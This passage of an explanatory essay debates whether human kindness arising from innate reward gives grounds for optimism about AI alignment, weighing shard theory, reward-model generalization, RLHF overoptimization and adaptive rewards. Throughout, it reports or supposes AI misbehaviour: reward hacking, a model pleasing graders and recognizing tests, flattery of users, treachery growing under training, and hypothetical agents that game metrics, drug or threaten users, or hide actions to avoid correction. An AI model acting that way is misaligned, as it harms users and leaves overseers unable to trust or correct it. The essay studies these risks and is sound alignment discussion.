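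Byrnes proposes a mechanism that begins with crude detectors in the brainstem for human faces, voices and touch. When they detect a person, the brain updates a learned model that recognizes signs of people in one's own thoughts. When nobody is present, the model stops learning but keeps working, so it can still trigger compassion for an absent friend. Repeatedly getting away with cheating absent friends doesn't teach most people to stop caring about them, because the model isn't learning at those moments.

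If this is right, human values are protected partly by an evaluator that is frozen most of the time and learns only when real people are there to provide an outside signal. But the mechanism is conjecture, which Byrnes presents as a simplified sketch, and his essay reports no experiment showing that this learning pauses when people are absent.

The same arrangement can preserve mistakes. Byrnes applies it to phobias, in which the thought of a spider causes alarm and the alarm then seems to confirm that the spider is dangerous. Someone may see thousands of harmless garden spiders without losing the fear, and may need carefully designed exposure therapy to correct it.

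Readers of the essay also questioned how much compassion protects anyone. One noted that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering daily without objecting. The presence of other people was evidently not enough to teach compassion for them. Another reader thought that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that most good behaviour owes more to the police and people's need for one another's cooperation than to compassion. Byrnes largely agreed with the second reader. He said he usually brings up human kindness to show that it is possible, and makes no claim about how common it is.

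## Whether the comparison supports optimism about AI alignment

Byrnes uses human kindness to show that a mind trained by reward can turn out kind. Some researchers draw stronger conclusions from it. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how rewards build human values. In 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose argued in an essay that AI is easy to control and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

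In shard theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and makes a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds, strengthening the thoughts that led to the joke. Those thoughts also generalize, so the person develops a lasting tendency to seek out friends. The genome doesn't need to contain the idea of friendship for this to happen.

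### The optimistic argument

Put together, the case that Pope, Belrose and Turner make runs roughly like this:

1. Innate reward is simple, at least compared with a large trained network.
2. It still produces people who mostly care about others, even though parents and teachers can only set examples, reward and punish.
3. Developers control an AI's rewards and data far better than evolution controlled ours.
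4. AI learns in a similar enough way for the comparison to hold. Pope describes both the brain and current AI as learning mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning on top.

If all four are true, training an AI to care about people should be easier than raising a child to do so.

Turner also argues that researchers should start by studying people. Whatever makes someone care about dogs or strangers is a physical process that already exists and that researchers could find, whereas a scheme for an ideal agent may not work at all.

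Much of the optimism comes from the control developers have over training. Evolution produced a reward function, and each brain then learned from whatever it encountered. In Pope's example, people who try ice cream come to want more because innate reward responds to sugar and fat, and nothing in evolution could withhold that reward. A developer who sees an AI picking up a bad habit can stop rewarding the habit, change the data, or restore an earlier copy and try again.

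Unlike parents, developers can also use gradient descent, which calculates how each weight in a network should change to improve the output. Pope explained in a reply to *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that this was what the original essay meant by calling AIs "white boxes". The method works even if the developer has no idea how the network functions inside.

Pope concedes that it isn't easy to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. This is the weak point of RLHF. For example, developers couldn't stop rewarding the chatbot for inventing trains until someone noticed that it was doing so.

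### How much the human example proves

Byrnes agrees that innate reward is simple, and guesses that it would take dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode. He doubts that this simplicity helps much with alignment. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns Go from a one-line reward function, and if the developers reversed its sign, the same network would become superhumanly good at losing. A short reward function can still be the wrong one, and nobody has written one that produces compassion.

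A commenter replied that reversing the sign is an extreme change, and that brains probably tolerate smaller ones. Some psychopaths had normal upbringings, which suggests that this tolerance has limits. Simplicity should at least make the right function easier to find, since developers can run many more experiments on AIs than anyone can on children.

RLHF, however, fits a reward model to adults' preferences rather than looking for that function. Byrnes thinks these preferences are a different kind of thing from innate drives. For instance, the innate basis of laughter might be an odd set of signals in the hypothalamus, while an adult's sense of humour depends on decades of learning. RLHF trains the reward model to capture the sense of humour, so the simplicity of the innate drive is no reason to expect the model to be accurate.

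Byrnes also thinks that parents get too much credit. Short of serious harm such as malnutrition or isolation, he finds it nearly as odd to say that parents shape children into kind adults as to say that they shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. If innate drives are mostly responsible for children growing up kind, the success of ordinary child-rearing shows only that crude training methods are enough for a learner that already has those drives.

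People also mostly deal with others about as powerful as themselves. A reader of Turner's work pointed out that people treat animals much worse than they treat each other. Another reader, a vegan, replied that some people do care about much weaker creatures, and that developers only need to find out how those people came to care. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes writes that European colonists killed or enslaved Native Americans when they could have traded with them, but that working adults look after pets, and retired parents they could easily rob. So powerful people can be kind to weaker ones, but human history gives no reason to count on it.

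### Small reward models

Another argument for optimism is that reward models are small and easy to train. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this argument in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge came to expect an AI's values to carry over to new situations better than its abilities do, whereas many people who worry about AI expect the opposite. This change of view followed a passing remark in a paper on RLHF that reward models usually generalize better than policies.

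Judging is often easier than doing. Checking a proof, for example, is often easier than finding one. Human writing discusses values extensively, so a pretrained model has plenty to learn them from. Millidge adds that young children know what they want, even in situations new to them, long before they are good at getting it. A reward model is often just a small network, or a single layer, on top of a much larger model.

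That last observation needs a caveat, because a single layer can be enough only when the model underneath has already learned to represent what matters. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) offers better evidence, since the whole network is small. Its models, with about 400 million parameters, rivalled ones more than 175 times larger at predicting preferences about reasoning and safety.

A reward model that predicts well on a fixed test can still be easy to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that policies overoptimized sooner against smaller reward models. Millidge acknowledges that a policy could find a reward model's weaknesses if it is the more powerful network and optimizes directly against the reward model without restraint. He thinks the policy is typically the more powerful network in current systems.

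Millidge also suggests that a reward model has room to be cautious and give a low score to anything it is uncertain about. This would have stopped the chatbot from inventing trains if the reward model had been able to detect its own uncertainty. But an ordinary reward model outputs a single number, which doesn't distinguish a confident 3 from a guess. Caution would also penalize good answers that are new, which are the kind a developer hopes an improving policy will write.

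Even an excellent judge may not produce an AI that cares about the qualities being judged. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps competence carry over to new situations more than it helps the tendency to act on human values. The main difficulty, it argues, is not that AIs misunderstand what their supervisors want. Byrnes makes a related point about reward functions that depend only on behaviour. An AI rewarded for confessing to bad intentions may learn to confess whether or not it has any.

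### Does the evaluator have to keep learning?

A critic of the optimists could say that people turn out well because their evaluator keeps learning along with them. A reward model stops learning when the policy starts to change, so we could learn little about RLHF from the human example.

The brain's innate reward function is also nearly fixed. The brain's critic keeps learning, but so does the critic in PPO. If a nearly fixed reward function can help produce kind adults, freezing the reward function doesn't by itself rule out alignment.

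Evolution tested innate reward on whole lifetimes of learning, over a huge number of generations, and people whose rewards led them to an early death left fewer descendants. (This selected for having children, and for kindness only where it helped with that.) A reward model is usually frozen before it has been tested against the policy that will exploit it, which is much less safe than freezing it after long testing.

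It isn't clear that a learning critic makes people kinder. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes that empathy arises when a learned predictor of one's own rewards generalizes to other people. Its author calls the essay "pretty speculative". For example, suppose a child burns her hand, and her critic learns to predict a reward of −5 when she sees a burn. When she later sees her brother burn his hand, the same prediction makes her wince.

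But nothing painful happens to the child, so if innate reward ignores the brother's pain, the reward is 0 and the prediction error is +5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction shrinks to −2.5, then to −1.25, and soon to almost zero. A critic that kept learning would lose this kind of empathy, while a frozen one would keep it. For empathy to last, something else has to support it, such as an innate reward that responds to other people's feelings. Byrnes rejects the idea that empathy comes by default and thinks people need innate social drives.

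Another reply to the objection is that developers can update reward models, which works when the new labels are right, as Wolf and colleagues found. This reply limits the objection to one way of training AI. It also creates a difficulty for the optimists, whose argument relies on developers being able to reset an AI and repeat an experiment exactly. Byrnes points out that an AI that never stops learning differs from the one developers tested as soon as it reads something new.

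Belrose answered that developers can include this learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and watching what happens. A commenter added that one newspaper rarely changes a person much. Byrnes agreed about the newspaper, but said the better comparison is how a person's values change over years in a job that nobody could have tested them on. Developers who made AI learn more as people do would therefore give up some of the control that is supposed to make it safer than people.

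Turner gives the remaining reply in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward shapes an agent without becoming what it wants. An AI rewarded for picking up rubbish develops habits of noticing rubbish, seeking it out and putting it away, but it doesn't necessarily care about the reward. If Turner is right, a flawed reward model need not produce an AI that tries to exploit every flaw, just as most people don't spend their lives trying to stimulate their own dopamine neurons.

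This is a reasonable answer to the fear that every AI trained by reward will want reward above all else, but it doesn't address overoptimization, which doesn't depend on the policy's goals. The odd phrase that scored 3 points too high spread simply because training reinforced it.

How widely Turner's claim applies is also in dispute. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern Branwen replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues give Branwen's view some support, since later versions of the model depended more on what they believed the grader rewarded. But Turner claimed that agents won't come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", and a model could follow its grader's wishes as a learned habit without valuing reward for its own sake. The experiments don't distinguish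 between these possibilities, though the difference may not matter much to a user the model has deceived.

### Selecting behaviour and building it

Byrnes's own main objection, in *Foom & Doom 2*, concerns where an AI's skilled behaviour comes from and has little to do with freezing. During pretraining, a language model turns what it observes directly into what it does. When it sees the letter "a" come next in a text, it becomes more likely to write "a" in the same place. Someone who watches a skateboarder, by contrast, learns what skateboarding looks like but takes it up only if they want to, perhaps because they admire the skater. If they despise the skater, they may become less likely to try it. In Byrnes's view, such wants ultimately come from reward, so the brain's reward builds behaviour from the start, whereas RLHF mostly selects among behaviours that a model has already learned from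 human text.

He illustrates this with guesses about how likely a model is to produce a correct answer to a hard request for a proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After RLHF | 1% |
| After training with automatic checkers | 30% |

Counted in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for 47 of about 49.5, or 95% of the improvement. For a user, though, nearly all the practical gain came after pretraining, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time is useless to them. Byrnes's measure suits his purpose, which is to find out where the behaviour came from, not when it became common.

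Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why today's chatbots are, in his view, mostly nice. Suppose that 60% of a pretrained model's behaviour is grumpy or incoherent, 38% is nice and stays nice, and 2% is nice only until betrayal would be advantageous. (He draws this as pie charts, and the numbers here are invented.) RLHF removes the grumpy or incoherent part. The other two look the same in training, so their ratio stays at 19 to 1 and the treacherous share rises only from 2% to 5%.

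Training on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds. If willingness to cheat doubles the odds of treacherous behaviour at each of five further stages, the share of treacherous behaviour rises from 5% to 63%. Byrnes thinks better training tasks could slow this, but he doesn't know whether anything could stop it.

On this account, chatbots got their kindness from human text, and RLHF has been safe because it changed them so little. A KL penalty would help even with a poor reward model, because it keeps the policy close to what the model learned from that text. The good behaviour of chatbots would also be almost no evidence that reward can build good values from scratch, which is what the comparison with children was supposed to show.

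Belrose didn't see why these differences between brains and language models should matter for safety, and denied that the optimists' argument depends on future AI resembling a language model. Another commenter doubted that the differences are as sharp as Byrnes claims. Police officers under extreme stress sometimes shoot a suspect who has already surrendered, as if completing a scene they had expected. In such cases a prediction seems to turn into an action that the person didn't want. It would take many more examples like this to show that most human behaviour comes from predictions.

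### As reinforcement learning grows

Byrnes says his rule of thumb may stop holding if reinforcement learning grows enough. It has already grown a lot since RLHF, which used a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining did. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, had used more than 10% as much computing as pretraining for its V3.2 model. Most developers don't publish the split, so these two figures may not be typical.

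The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning also overstates how much it changes a model. As Byrnes notes, most of this computing goes into generating attempts, and training makes relatively few updates to the weights. In the command-line experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, generating attempts took 80% of the computing used for reinforcement learning. At that rate, a developer that divided its computing equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning would use only a tenth of the total to learn from the attempts.

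A more direct test is whether what a model learns before reinforcement learning survives it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested this on a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 invented documents about AIs that chose to behave well, a second on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers, but no safety training.

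On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. The difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversation, the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved about as well as the one that had read about good AIs, and better on one test. When the models worked as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three averages didn't differ significantly. The researchers concluded that on tests less closely related to the documents, additional reinforcement learning outweighed what the models had read.

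This weakens the hope that good values put in early will simply persist. But it doesn't fit Byrnes's pie charts very well either, because reinforcement learning that rewarded only success didn't make the model steadily nastier. Its behaviour improved during that training on every conversation test except one about blackmail.

The documents contained about 340 million tokens, which is very little compared with pretraining, so the experiment can't show that the influence of all human text fades in the same way. The improvement is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's researchers warn that the extra documents may have made models better at recognizing tests, and a model learning to please graders, as o3 seems to have done, might well score higher on tests of good behaviour.

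### Rewards that adapt to the user

If reinforcement learning does become the main way to train AI, someone has to decide what it rewards. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience instead of human data. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped to invent temporal-difference learning. They propose using a neural network as the reward function and having it keep learning from its users.

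The network would combine measurements from the world to suit a user's goal. It might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or exam results for someone learning Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination in response, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* adds that Silver and Sutton expect constant contact with the real world to help agents notice unintended consequences. Silver has said that if an agent told to make paperclips began to distress people, its reward would change before the agent covered the world in paperclips, though he doesn't claim to have the full answer.

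Byrnes expects this plan to fail even though, unlike with a frozen reward model, new information from people keeps correcting the reward. Suppose the agent earns half a point per thousand steps recorded and one point per hour the user sleeps. If the user walks 10,000 steps and sleeps for 8 hours, the agent earns 13 points. The agent could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, register 100,000 steps and earn 58. After the user complains, the network stops counting steps. The agent can then earn twice as much as on a normal night by drugging the user to sleep for 16 hours. Each complaint removes one trick but leaves another, much as the chatbot went from inventing trains to promising refunds.

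Byrnes imagines a network that can weight 100 different measurements. He argues that every possible combination would lead to something terrible if a capable enough agent pursued it, so choosing cleverly among them wouldn't help. He supports this with examples rather than a proof, and admits that he had to guess at some details of Silver and Sutton's brief proposal. They also mention a version in which human feedback is the agent's overall objective. Byrnes replies that the agent could then threaten people into giving good feedback, or change them so that they gave it willingly.

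A mild form of this doesn't require a superhuman agent. GPT-4o learned to flatter users, who liked some of the flattery, and their approval was part of the problem. Unlike the pain of a burnt hand, satisfaction is a feeling that an agent can talk a user into.

Byrnes accepts that correcting agents after they misbehave works well today, and expects it to keep working for some time. It would stop working once an agent could foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it was doing. He considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would give an agent less reason to seize control, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He thinks a good reward function probably exists, but that nobody has found one.

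### What each side has to defend

Pope, Belrose and Turner have to defend the premise that control over rewards and data makes up for not knowing which rewards made people kind. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to Approval Reward, a part of innate reward that he thinks plays an outsized role in human morality and self-image. Optimists expect powerful AI to have something like it, as people and today's language models seem to, while pessimists don't. An optimist who relies on the human example therefore has to explain where an AI would get something similar. Pretraining on human text is one possible source, but then the case for optimism rests on that text rather than on how children learn from reward.

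The argument that frozen reward models cause misalignment depends on the premise that people turn out well because their critic keeps learning, rather than because of the innate drives it learns from. This premise is hard to reconcile with addiction, in which the critic keeps learning but the person's choices get worse.

Byrnes has to defend his prediction that the most powerful AI will get its behaviour mainly from reinforcement learning, as he thinks brains do. He also has to defend his prediction that this will displace the decency models learn from human text, unless someone designs a reward that makes kindness worthwhile in itself. If developers can preserve that decency as reinforcement learning grows, his argument leaves room for optimism about language models, though not about the brain-like AI he expects to replace them.
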